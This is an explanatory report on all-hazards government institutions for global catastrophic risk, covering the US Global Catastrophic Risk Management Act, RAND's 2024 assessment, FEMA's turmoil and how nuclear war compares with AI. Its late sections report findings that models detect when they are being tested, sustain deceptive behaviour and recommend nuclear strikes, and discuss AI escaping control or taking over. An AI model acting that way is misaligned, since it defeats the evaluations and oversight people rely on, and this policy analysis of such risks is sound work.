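# All-hazards government institutions for global catastrophic risk

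## What is an all-hazards institution, and what can it be asked to do?

An all-hazards institution is a law, office or process whose mandate covers many kinds of catastrophe. A typical one deals with floods, epidemics and power cuts, while the most ambitious also cover nuclear war, supervolcanoes and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Specialist bodies each handle one kind of threat, such as nuclear weapons or AI. Governments can therefore assign work on the very worst events to either type of institution. In 2022 the US Congress chose the all-hazards approach, at least for assessment, when its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate a single study of the dangers that could set back civilization worldwide.

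The broad approach began with emergencies much smaller than global catastrophes. Planners used to sort disasters by cause, separating natural ones from technical ones. By the early 1990s, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli and others were questioning this practice, according to *Perennial disaster patterns in Central Europe since 2000*, a 2025 study of hospital planning. They wanted planners to look at how a disaster affects a society and its institutions, whatever its cause.

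### Hazards, threats and common tasks

A hazard is a possible source of harm. FEMA's *Hazard Mitigation and Emergency Management*, a training course, separates natural hazards, such as earthquakes and floods, from manmade ones, which people create on purpose or by accident. Risk is the probability that a hazard will have a given impact on people, services and buildings, so a volcano on an uninhabited island is a hazard that poses little risk. Many planners use "threat" only for deliberate harm such as terrorism, but Congress also applied it to asteroids and supervolcanoes in the 2022 Act.

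The all-hazards approach means planning around the consequences and tasks that many emergencies share, instead of writing a separate plan for each cause. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), the basic US guide for state and local planners, gives an example. A flood, a wildfire and a chemical release differ in speed and in the area they affect, but each may force officials to order an evacuation and open shelters, and that work is much the same each time. Planners therefore describe it once, in a base plan, and add annexes for what is specific to each hazard. FEMA suggests annexes for drought, tornadoes, pandemics, volcanic ash, cyber incidents and radiological incidents, among others, but no heading in its list names nuclear war or AI.

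Hospitals can work the same way. *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini et al., 2012) reports that Israeli hospitals use similar admission sites, staff assignments and equipment stores for mass-casualty, toxic and biological emergencies. They change only the parts that a particular hazard requires, such as isolation rooms for a biological event or decontamination for a toxic one. *Measuring healthcare preparedness* (2012), by the US health preparedness officials Marcozzi and Lurie, describes the principle in terms of core capabilities, which are things an emergency system can do, such as warn the public, shelter people or restore power. A hospital needs most of the same things for one kind of disaster as for another.

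An all-hazards approach requires planners to consider all the hazards they can identify, then use that analysis to decide which risks to spend scarce planning money on. They also build the functions needed in most disasters, chiefly warning, evacuation and shelter, as a baseline they can adapt when something unforeseen happens. The approach does not require planning for every possible eventuality, though many emergency managers interpret the name that way, according to the magazine Government Technology. No jurisdiction could afford such planning, even if it could foresee every hazard.

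When US health regulators required hospitals to adopt all-hazards planning in 2016, their rule said that such planning does not specifically address every possible threat, according to ASHE, the hospital engineers' society. *State Operations Manual Appendix Z* (2021), the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services handbook that inspectors follow, does not require a hospital to write a procedure for each hazard, since it may evacuate for a fire exactly as it would for a flood. The hospital must still address each type of hazard somewhere in its programme and note where the response differs, for instance whether staff need protective equipment to evacuate during a biological attack. A government that applies the same approach correctly can therefore include a danger in its risk analysis without giving it a separate plan.

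### Global catastrophic and existential risk

After most disasters, the rest of the country or the world can send help, but this might not be possible after the events that the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" describe. In the 2022 Act, now part of the U.S. Code, Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale, and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The Act's examples of such threats are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt and drastic climate change, and dangers from emerging technologies. The definition does not name AI, but emerging technologies include it.

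Researchers define these risks differently from the Act. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey written in 2019, counts a risk as global catastrophic if it could plausibly kill at least a tenth of humanity. Its existential risks include both extinction and a drastic, permanent curtailment of society's progress. A nuclear war that left a few hundred million survivors who never rebuilt an industrial civilization would be existential by the survey's definition, but only a global catastrophe under the Act.

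Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite other thresholds, from a quarter of the world's population down to between ten thousand and ten million deaths, and call them arbitrary. They care more about whether humanity recovers afterwards, survives in a diminished state or dies out. They judge the aftermath to be the largest uncertainty in the field, because researchers have studied the causes of catastrophes more than their effects on people.

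### Assessing, coordinating, preparing, preventing

A mandate over many hazards may contain any of four jobs, and a legislature can hand over one and withhold the rest.

Assessing means working out which catastrophes could happen, how likely each is and how much harm it would do. For nuclear war, an assessor estimates its likelihood and how many people would die from blast, fallout and the crop failures that smoke in the upper atmosphere could cause. For AI, the assessor judges how likely it is that people will misuse a powerful system or that developers will lose control of one, and what would follow.

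Several departments usually share responsibility for the same problem, and a coordinator settles who does what. For nuclear war, that could mean getting the defence ministry, diplomats and civil emergency planners to work from one scenario. For AI, a coordinator might connect the officials who test new models with those responsible for the power grid and hospitals.

Preparing and responding belong together because an agency builds capabilities before an event to use them after it. In a nuclear war, survivors would need warning, shelter from fallout, food and a government that still functioned. If an attacker used AI to shut down the electricity supply, an emergency agency would have to restore power and get water and medicine to people, much as it does after a storm.

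Preventing a catastrophe means acting on its causes. Governments try to lower the chance of nuclear war through arms control and better relations between rivals. They can lower the chance of an AI catastrophe through safer designs and through rules on what developers may build or release. Emergency agencies seldom have the power to do these things. US doctrine lists prevention as one of the five mission areas of national preparedness, alongside protection, mitigation, response and recovery, but there the word means stopping terrorist attacks.

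Assessment is the easiest job to separate from the others. Officials can rate the risk of a nuclear exchange for a government's list of risks without controlling any shelters or missiles. In a March 2025 executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, President Trump directed the national security adviser to coordinate a National Risk Register that would quantify natural and malign risks to US infrastructure. The numbers are meant to inform intelligence work, investment and the federal budget, but the order attaches no spending or regulatory powers to the register.

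### The institutions and their neighbours

All-hazards institutions come in several forms:

- A statute, such as the 2022 Act, creates duties and deadlines.
- A national risk register, such as the United Kingdom's, is the published list that officials draw from an internal and often classified national risk assessment, usually with a score for likelihood and for impact.
- An emergency agency, such as FEMA, plans for disasters and helps run the response.
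- A central risk office, usually close to the head of government, collects the judgements of departments and presses them about gaps; in Britain the Cabinet Office has this role.

FEMA's place in government is unsettled. A bill in Congress would take the agency out of DHS (Recamara, 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). A House committee passed it in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*).

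Specialist bodies include the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile; the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear material; and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. Specialist bodies can be poorly resourced. Rhodes and Kemp found that the organisation overseeing the Chemical Weapons Convention had about 500 staff and €70 million a year, while the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people. They also found separate global arrangements for different hazards, but no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response to them.

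The two kinds of institution also rely on each other. Space agencies and scientists track asteroids and study how to deflect them, but they leave most preparation for an impact to general disaster bodies. Those bodies would face global cooling and broken infrastructure, which a supervolcano or the smoke from a nuclear war could also cause. Specialists do much of the work in broad assessments, too. For the assessment that followed from the 2022 Act, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, assigned nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes and other threats to separate teams of analysts.

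### Shared capacity or diluted attention

Advocates of cross-risk policy expect one effort to help against many threats. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) argues for this in a policy series for national governments, which covers AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, biotechnology and ecological tipping points. Most of the obstacles it identifies are not specific to any one hazard: leaders with short horizons, and bureaucracies that are slow to take up new issues, manage risk poorly, lack technical expertise or fail to imagine the worst. If CSER is right, a government that improves its risk management, its study of possible futures and its scientific staff will understand all of these threats better. CSER also wants governments to examine extreme risks "holistically". *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report from CSER,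 the UN's disaster risk office and two partners, also looks for shared causes in how societies invest in infrastructure, political systems, military capacity and technology.

Baum and Barrett, who founded a US think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, offer a method. Their integrated assessment puts all the risks into one study and asks what they are, how big they are, which actions would reduce them, and by how much. The cost-effectiveness of an action is then

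(P₀ − P₁) × X ÷ C

where P₀ is the probability of global catastrophe without the action, P₁ the probability with it, X the severity of the catastrophe and C the cost. Take two invented cases. A food reserve costs $100 million and lowers the probability by two in a million; a crisis hotline costs $20 million and lowers it by one in a million. The hotline buys two and a half times as much safety per dollar, and X makes no difference to the ranking because it is the same on both sides. With a fixed budget the task becomes what mathematicians call a knapsack problem: choose the most valuable set of items that still fits in the bag. Baum and Barrett concede that a single X hides real differences, since a catastrophe from which humanity recovers is not as bad as extinction.

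Capacity can be shared across risks when one action lowers several of them. Spare capacity in supply chains helps whenever factories, ships or workers are out of action. Food stockpiles and ways of growing food locally would help after a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or a volcanic eruption, all of which can block sunlight. Analysis is also easier when an action reduces two risks, because it matters less which of them is larger. Baum and Barrett eventually reframe their questions in terms of systems of risk and suites of actions.

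They acknowledge that the overlap is limited. Hardened electrical equipment protects against solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear weapon, but little else. Resilience is useless if the initial disaster kills everyone, and one of their two examples is a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans, that wipes out humanity in pursuit of its goals. Prevention is also often specific to the threat. The New START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, while an AI developer has to design safe goals into a system, though some treaties and forums could cover several weapons or technologies at once. Some actions reduce one risk while adding another. A superintelligence with safe goals might avert other catastrophes, so the decision to launch one depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. On this account, the case for shared capacity is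 good for preparing and much weaker for preventing, and part of the AI risk is beyond what any emergency agency could handle.

Sceptics expect a broad mandate to dilute attention. In *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning*, Peleg, Bodas and colleagues (2021) argue that a pandemic has little in common with other disasters. They think COVID-19 undermined the approach's assumptions about early warning, the medical response, help from abroad and the choice of a lead agency. They propose a "Top-Hazards Approach", in which each place ranks its hazards by likelihood and severity and plans differently for inherently different events. The paper is a perspective article based on one pandemic. Its proposed ranking would still require somebody to compare hazards, so the objection is more to preparing for all hazards in the same way than to assessing them together.

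The US government has moved in the same direction. In the order that called for a National Risk Register, Trump also told officials to recommend changes to move preparedness policy away from an all-hazards approach and shift infrastructure policy to a "risk-informed" one. The order defines neither term. All-hazards planning already starts from an analysis of risk, so some of the disagreement may be about terminology.

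Other sceptics worry less about dilution than about capture, where a broad agency focuses on whichever threat dominates politics and neglects the rest. American local emergency managers faced this pressure when DHS grants emphasised terrorism prevention while their communities still needed protection from natural hazards. Capture would not necessarily hurt work on nuclear war or AI, since either could become the dominant threat, but the agency would then neglect the other hazards it was supposed to cover.

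## What does the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act require, and what has been done?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires an assessment of the worst risks, a plan for looking after civilians in a catastrophe, and an exercise to test the plan, but it does not make anyone responsible for preventing a catastrophe. The only clear result so far is an assessment that RAND published under contract in October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline for a report to Congress.

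### From the Senate bill to the statute

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 4488, on 23 June 2022. Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, offered a substitute text, which the Senate's homeland security committee adopted on 3 August and approved by voice vote. The committee filed its report on 13 December. A further revision became law on 23 December as Title LXXIII of Public Law 117-263, the annual defence authorisation act. Most of it is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, starting at section 821.

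The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs made the case for the bill in less than a page of its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The committee accepted that global catastrophes are unlikely and hard to foresee, but thought that strategies made in advance could provide some resilience. It mentioned AI as a technology people might abuse with catastrophic results.

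As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) required the President to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days, with a senior representative of the President and a FEMA deputy administrator as co-chairs. The version the Senate printed in December, after a Senate committee amended the bill, kept the interagency committee. The enacted law omits it and instead requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator to coordinate the assessment with senior designees of 16 listed sets of officials, and with anyone else they consider appropriate.

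| | Bill as introduced | Committee version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The President, with an interagency committee | The President, with an interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator |
| Listed partners | 16 sets of officials, including DHS and FEMA | 18 sets, including DHS and FEMA | 16 sets, besides DHS and FEMA |
| Risk report | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years | Within a year, then every ten years |
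| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | 30 years ahead | 30 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report on continuity plans | Within 180 days of the risk report | Within 180 days of the risk report | No |
| Strategy for civilians' basic needs | Public, within a year | Public, no deadline | No deadline, no duty to publish |
| Exercise | Within a year of an implementation plan | Within a year of the strategy | Within a year of the strategy |

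The change of leader weakened the mandate, because a President can order every department to contribute, while the Secretary of Homeland Security is one of several cabinet members. Under section 825, the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The Secretary therefore could not use the Act to compel the Defense or Energy Department to supply an estimate for nuclear war.

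Congress also changed the list of partners, removing the Director of National Intelligence, the National Intelligence Council and the chair of the Federal Reserve, and adding the Secretary of Transportation. Intelligence helps in judging how likely nuclear war and hostile uses of AI are, because both depend partly on what other governments and groups intend. DHS may still invite the intelligence agencies as "other stakeholders", but the law does not require it to.

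The final law omits the bill's required report on continuity of government, the arrangements that keep essential state functions running during and after a catastrophe. This is perhaps the most important omission for nuclear war preparedness. The original bill required the President to tell Congress whether existing plans could keep those functions going after a global catastrophe, whether the policies behind them needed revision and what an adequate programme would cost. The committee had added a review of gaps in technology and a plan to involve senior leaders more in exercises, which the law also omits.

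### Money

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, reported on the committee's version in November 2022. It expected the bill to require no direct spending, meaning spending that happens without a yearly vote, and to change revenue by between zero and $500,000 over 2023–2032. CBO did not estimate the discretionary costs, which Congress funds through annual appropriations.

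Staff time, research and exercises all come out of annual appropriations, so the zero in CBO's table does not mean the work would be free. The Act has no funding clause. DHS's Science and Technology Directorate paid for an assessment by sponsoring the RAND study, but the planning and exercise that come afterwards have no funding under the Act.

### The report to Congress

The Secretary had until 23 December 2023 to send the first report to the Senate committees on homeland security and armed services and the House committees on transportation and armed services. Another report is due every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033.

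DHS and FEMA asked for help from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded research centre that RAND runs for DHS. The centre produced *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND announced on 31 October 2024 in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The report's results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy". Willis and colleagues expected their analysis to help inform FEMA's response to the Act, which suggests that they did not regard it as the whole response.

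Their list of tasks matches much of what Congress ordered, with some gaps.

| What Congress required | What RAND undertook |
|---|---|
| Expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over 30 years | Not on the task list |
| Estimates for the most concerning threats, where feasible and credible | Yes, for six threats |
| A comprehensive list of potential threats, however unlikely | Scenarios for the same six threats |
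| Technical assessments and lay explanations | A chapter on each threat |
| Limits on assessment and ways to overcome them | Yes |
| A ten-year forecast | Yes |
| Proposals for assessing the risks in future | Yes |
| Recommendations for legislation | Not on the task list |

Congress would have learned from a cumulative estimate how likely at least one such catastrophe is within 30 years, and how bad the consequences could be. RAND considered the evidence too sparse to put probabilities at the centre of its work. That may be good scientific judgement, but Congress included the qualifier "where reasonably feasible and credible" only in the clause on individual threats, not in the clause on cumulative risk. DHS could have used the required section on the limits of assessment to explain why any total would be unreliable, but it would still have had to give Congress the estimate.

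The six threats are also not a comprehensive list. They are the examples in the Act, with AI and synthetic biology representing all emerging technologies. Willis and colleagues use a large solar storm, which could disable electricity grids, to illustrate how governments can manage a risk, but they do not assess solar storms as a threat.

It is hard to tell how far DHS coordinated with the other departments. In their acknowledgements, Willis and colleagues thank named staff of DHS, FEMA and the Department of Health and Human Services, along with many unnamed people. Of these three bodies, only the health department is among the 16 listed sets of officials. Acknowledgements are a poor record of consultation, though, and DHS may have approached the others separately. Still, RAND used only unclassified, nonsensitive literature, so its study cannot show what the defence, energy or intelligence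 agencies know privately about nuclear risk.

No report from DHS itself to the four committees appears to be public, but DHS may have sent one. Both Senate versions required an unclassified report, with an optional classified annex, but Congress left that requirement out of the law. DHS could also have forwarded RAND's study as its own submission, which would have given Congress a serious assessment but not the cumulative estimate, the comprehensive list or the legislative proposals.

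Some readers still took RAND's study to be the official assessment. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*) credited it to DHS and called it the US government's first. He thought the study was better than the White House-led National Climate Assessment because a research centre at arm's length from political appointees had produced it. This argument has some force for the quality of the analysis but less for accountability, because a Secretary who signs a report to Congress has to answer for its conclusions, while nobody in government has to answer for RAND's.

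Pielke also wanted an update every year or two instead of every ten years. The Act sets the same interval for AI and supervolcanoes, although the case for more frequent updates is strongest for AI and weakest for supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues describe AI as advancing rapidly and too uncertain to forecast confidently, whereas the probability of a supervolcanic eruption barely changes from one decade to the next.

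### The annex on civilians' basic needs

Section 824 requires DHS to prepare for catastrophes by adding an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans align federal departments' work with the national planning frameworks for disasters. Each annex must include a strategy for the health, safety and general welfare of civilians in a catastrophe. The committee's version of the bill defined civilians' basic needs as food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety.

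Congress gave the strategy four aims:

- meet the basic needs of people in the United States whom a catastrophe has affected;
- coordinate the response with states, local and tribal governments, companies and relief organisations;
- encourage personal and local readiness, so that people rely less on government relief;
- build partnerships with allies to provide relief services and goods.

The strategy must also cover public alerts during periods of heightened threat, domestic supplies of critical goods, and the legal powers the government would use. Officials have to explain how it would work if several levels of critical infrastructure were out of action for a long time.

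The same section requires planners to assume that a catastrophe has destroyed infrastructure or taken it offline, possibly including transport, communications, energy, healthcare and water. They must also assume that state, local and tribal governments are equally affected or largely unable to function, and that the emergency exceeds what those governments can handle under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster relief law. Finally, they must assume that the armed forces can give little help because they are fighting a war or are affected by the catastrophe themselves.

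In an ordinary disaster, local officials respond first, the state supports them, and the federal government adds money and supplies. Under the assumptions, local and state governments could not respond, and the military could not serve as backup. The assumptions specify consequences rather than a cause, as all-hazards planning is supposed to do. A large nuclear attack could meet all of them. An AI-assisted attack on the power grid might meet several if the blackout lasted for weeks. They fit a pandemic less well, because it leaves power stations intact, though it may leave them short of staff.

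Although the Act addresses global catastrophes, its strategy concerns civilians affected by incidents in the United States. The strategy's main international element is help from allies, who might have no food to spare after a nuclear winter or a supereruption.

### Deadlines that depend on one another

Sections 7306 to 7308 of the public law cover the exercise, the recommendations and the final report. They are legally binding, although the U.S. Code prints them as a note below section 824. Within a year of the annex, the FEMA Administrator must lead an exercise to test the strategy, as part of the national exercise programme. Within a year of the exercise, the Secretary must send Congress an after-action report and an account of how DHS developed the strategy. DHS must also recommend any further powers that agencies need and actions to close gaps in preparedness.

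But the annex has no deadline. The exercise cannot fall due until the annex exists, and the report cannot fall due until the exercise has taken place, so DHS can delay all three indefinitely without missing a deadline. Portman and Peters's original bill set a tighter schedule. If Congress had enacted it on the same day in December 2022, the strategy would have been due by December 2023, the implementation plan by March 2024, the exercise by March 2025 and the final report by March 2026.

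In October 2024, Willis and colleagues called their work the foundation for fulfilling the Act's other requirements, which implies that many of those requirements had not yet been met. It is unclear whether DHS has since finished the annex or FEMA has held the exercise. The lack of public information is again only weak evidence of inaction, because Congress also dropped the clause that would have made the strategy public.

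### A new preparedness policy in 2025

Trump's executive order of March 2025 called for a move from an all-hazards to a "risk-informed" approach, but it did not repeal the Act. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one directs officials to implement the order consistently with existing law. It does not mention the Act, nuclear war or AI. It gives cyberattacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather as examples of risks.

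The White House set its own officials a demanding timetable, counted from 18 March 2025:

- by 16 June 2025, publish a National Resilience Strategy;
- by 14 September, review policies on critical infrastructure and on continuity of government;
- by 13 November, review preparedness and response policies, and develop a National Risk Register;
- by 18 March 2026, propose a simpler version of the overlapping lists of "functions" around which the government organises its emergency work.

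The continuity review partly revives an idea that Congress had dropped. It covers Executive Order 13961, from 2020, which under the original Senate bill would have been tested against global catastrophes. But the review aims to modernise and streamline continuity arrangements and to achieve an enduring state of readiness, and officials could meet those aims without asking whether the government would still function after a nuclear war.

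The review of preparedness policy may complicate the Act's annex. The documents that officials must reconsider include Presidential Policy Directive 8, the 2011 directive behind the national planning frameworks. The annex belongs in the operational plans that put those frameworks into practice. If the White House replaces the plans, DHS will have to decide where to put the annex's strategy, which the law still requires.

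The order and the Act also conflict over who should do the work. The order makes it US policy that states, local governments and individuals should take a larger part in preparedness, with support from Washington. The Act also asks for personal and local readiness, but its strategy has to work when state and local governments have largely stopped functioning, which is when a policy of relying more on them helps least. For now the order's effect is limited. Mattson, in *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, told members of the National Association of Counties that the order produces recommendations and shifts no responsibilities or costs to them.

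### The resilience strategy and the risk register

The Biden administration had already published its own *National Resilience Strategy* (White House, 2025) in its last weeks, calling for collective action in the face of an "increasingly dynamic risk landscape". Trump's replacement, the *National Resilience Strategy* (White House, 2026), came out in June 2026, about a year after its deadline. In the opening letter, Trump promises that "no adversary or danger" will be able to hold the country at risk. The White House's press release (2026) puts more weight on adversaries, and presents resilience as a way to deter them as well as to reduce the consequences of a crisis.

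Deterrence is relevant to nuclear war and to a foreign government that might use AI to attack the grid, but not to a supervolcano or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. The second purpose, reducing consequences, could cover all of these, so preparation for hazards that can't be deterred depends largely on how agencies divide their effort between the two purposes.

The National Risk Register was due in November 2025 but does not appear to be public. It may never have to be, because the order uses "publish" for the strategy but only "coordinate the development" for the register. The register is also limited to "natural and malign" risks, while the Act covers both intentional and accidental threats from emerging technologies. Read literally, "natural and malign" excludes AI accidents, though an official could interpret the phrase more flexibly and include them.

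Even familiar risks are difficult to quantify. FEMA runs a National Risk Index, which compares natural hazards across American communities. *Disaster Risk* (2026), a September 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that FEMA only partially followed leading practices for risk assessment and information quality in building and running the index. A register that included nuclear war or AI would have far less evidence to draw on for those risks than the records of past losses that exist for floods and hurricanes.

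### FEMA and USAID

The Act relies on FEMA more than on any other agency, and FEMA has had two turbulent years. President Trump threatened to abolish it days into his second term, and in January 2025 he also created the FEMA Review Council to assess it. The council collected 1,387 survey responses, held 17 listening sessions and heard from all 50 states and at least 20 tribal nations (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Officials were supposed to use the council's findings in their review of preparedness policy, but its final report came out in May 2026, six months after that review was due.

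According to the Congressional Research Service, the council called it "imperative" to phase in its recommendations over two to three years. If the administration follows that advice, FEMA will be reorganising until at least 2028. The House bill that would take FEMA out of DHS had no Senate companion as of May 2026. If the House bill passed, the Secretary and the Administrator, who coordinate the Act's work together, would no longer be in the same department.

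The agency also lost many staff. *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA* (Aoun Angueira, 2026) described mass departures, disrupted grant programmes and delays to disaster aid while Kristi Noem was Secretary of Homeland Security. FEMA still had more than 20,000 employees in August 2026. It can be told to coordinate the response to emergencies outside the Stafford Act, and the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* notes that the incidents it supports have become more numerous, larger and more complex. Work on an annex with no deadline or budget has to compete with these incidents for staff.

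In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), one of the Act's listed partners, and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department. USAID had led American relief work after disasters abroad, and the Senate committee had added it to the list. The State Department is also listed, so DHS can still consult it about relief agreements with allies. But DHS can no longer draw on a separate agency with long experience of delivering food and medicine where local services have collapsed.

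By the summer of 2026 the administration seemed more likely to shrink FEMA than to abolish it. Shutt (2026), in *As FEMA's future hangs in the balance, Senate advances nominee*, reported in July that the administration was weighing proposals to reduce the agency's role. On 7 August the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as Administrator. He had run FEMA temporarily in 2025 and lost the job after publicly opposing its elimination. Frank (2026), in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, reported that an overhaul was now likely. Hamilton was the first permanent Administrator of Trump's second term. The Act makes the Administrator responsible for the exercise, and the post had been without a permanent holder for more than a year and a half.

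## Can one assessment compare nuclear war with AI?

A single assessment can examine both nuclear war and AI, show how each affects the other, and make clear that the evidence on nuclear war is much better. It cannot yet establish which is the greater danger. In their 2024 study for DHS, for example, Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about six threats and got very different kinds of answer.

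### RAND's common framework

For each threat, the RAND team first described the ways it could develop, which they call pathways. They then considered four types of consequence:

- mortality, in bands that run from millions of deaths or fewer to billions or more within a few years;
- ecosystem instability, meaning damage to the natural systems that people depend on;
- societal instability, meaning disruption to economies and governments;
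- reduced human capability, meaning a loss of health, social ties or control over one's surroundings.

They included more than deaths because an event that killed relatively few people could still be a catastrophe if it brought civil society to a halt. This choice matters especially for AI, because if AI systems gradually took over the decisions that people now make, the result might rank low on mortality but high on lost capability.

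The team also judged how likely each threat is, whether the risk will grow over the next decade, and how good the evidence is. Finally, they used qualitative judgement to place the threats on a chart showing the geographic extent of the consequences and the quality of the evidence.

| Threat | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Quality of evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Damage to climate and ecosystems, then deaths and social instability | Clear that supereruptions happen; limited on when, where and global effects | Constant |
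| Asteroid or comet | 30 metres wide, about every 100 years; 300 metres, every 100,000; 3 km, every 10 million | Devastation of a city, a country or the globe; possible extinction | Geological record and observations of the sky | Constant or falling |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Deaths, ecosystem damage, slower growth | Robust for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Rising |
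| Severe pandemic | No overall figure | Mass illness and death | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered diseases | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to above 80% this century | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Worsens other catastrophes; could destabilise society and disempower people | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |

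The figures for volcanoes and asteroids are frequencies, which scientists estimate from rocks and telescopes. The nuclear figure is a range of opinions. Its upper end has no obvious source in the nuclear chapter, where the highest number in the table of estimates is about 54%. That is the mathematician Martin Hellman's probability of a large-scale nuclear war by 2100. Hellman starts from a risk of about 1% a year, within a range of 0.3% to 3%. If the annual probability p stays constant, the probability of at least one war in n years is

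1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An annual risk of 1% compounds to 54% over 77 years, and the ends of Hellman's range compound to about 21% and 90%. Hellman's method can therefore produce a figure above 80%, but only if the high annual rate is correct and stays constant.

These are also probabilities of war, not of global catastrophe or extinction. Willis and colleagues cite a Forecasting Research Institute study that questioned nuclear experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The experts put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8% and the superforecasters at 4%. For extinction through nuclear war, the figures were 0.55% and 0.074%.

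According to the summary of RAND's study, ecological damage from a nuclear war could end in extinction, but the nuclear chapter is more reassuring. It considers an attack in which 50 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, hit every city of at least ten million people. In the worst case, less than 165 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, compared with 750 million to 2,500 million tonnes from the asteroid impact that coincided with the end of the dinosaurs. The team concluded that nuclear weapons would cause extinction only if somebody designed and used them to kill everyone.

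AI has no destructive physical force of its own, so Willis and colleagues treat it mainly as an amplifier of other dangers. People could use it to cause a catastrophe, or a system in a critical role could act against human goals. In surveys they cite from 2016 and 2022, the median AI researcher gave advanced AI a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction. The median was 2% in a similar 2019 survey. Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years. That lack of evidence does not show that the probability is low, and their chapter on method warns readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability.

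### Evidence on AI since 2024

The judgement that AI risk had little empirical support dates from 2024, and researchers have learned a good deal since. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises an expert report that more than 30 countries backed in February 2026. According to the report, 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology had potential for misuse, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. Some models had also learned to tell when they were being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

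*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also cites two studies of how models behave. In one, models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. In the other, models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The simulation resembled the two-sided rivalry of around 1958 to 1962 and could not show how far real leaders would defer to a machine's advice.

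This evidence covers the early steps toward catastrophe, namely whether AI can help an attacker, whether it deceives, and what it recommends. It makes RAND's description of AI takeover as a philosophical thought exercise look dated. But it doesn't show how often those steps would lead to mass death or a permanent loss of control, so "deeply uncertain" is still a fair description of the probability.

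### Whether to give a probability

Congress had asked for probabilities, but Willis and colleagues did not make them central, partly because evidence is sparse. AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and scientists poorly understand the causes of extreme climate change. Analysts often fill such gaps with structured estimates from experts, but the RAND team would have had little confidence in the answers. They also thought the six threats arise from such different processes that a focus on probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

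They wrote storylines instead, tracing each threat from cause to consequence. A nuclear storyline might start with a crisis and a false warning, then lead to a launch, burning cities, soot in the stratosphere and failed harvests. Scientists can model the later steps to some extent, but nobody can give reliable odds for the launch. An official planning food supplies can use this storyline without knowing the odds.

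Some critics would leave probability estimates out of AI policy. Forecasters can extrapolate from past cases or derive a probability from a theory. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that neither method works for human extinction through AI, because it is too unlike anything in the past and nobody has an adequate theory of it. On this view, a government that relied on such an estimate would lack the justification that legitimate policy needs. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, whose author likes to quantify uncertainty, still argues that a 15% probability of AI doom differs in structure from the probability that a bridge will collapse.

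The disagreement among forecasters supports the critics. Lohn cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, while concerned participants put it at 25%.

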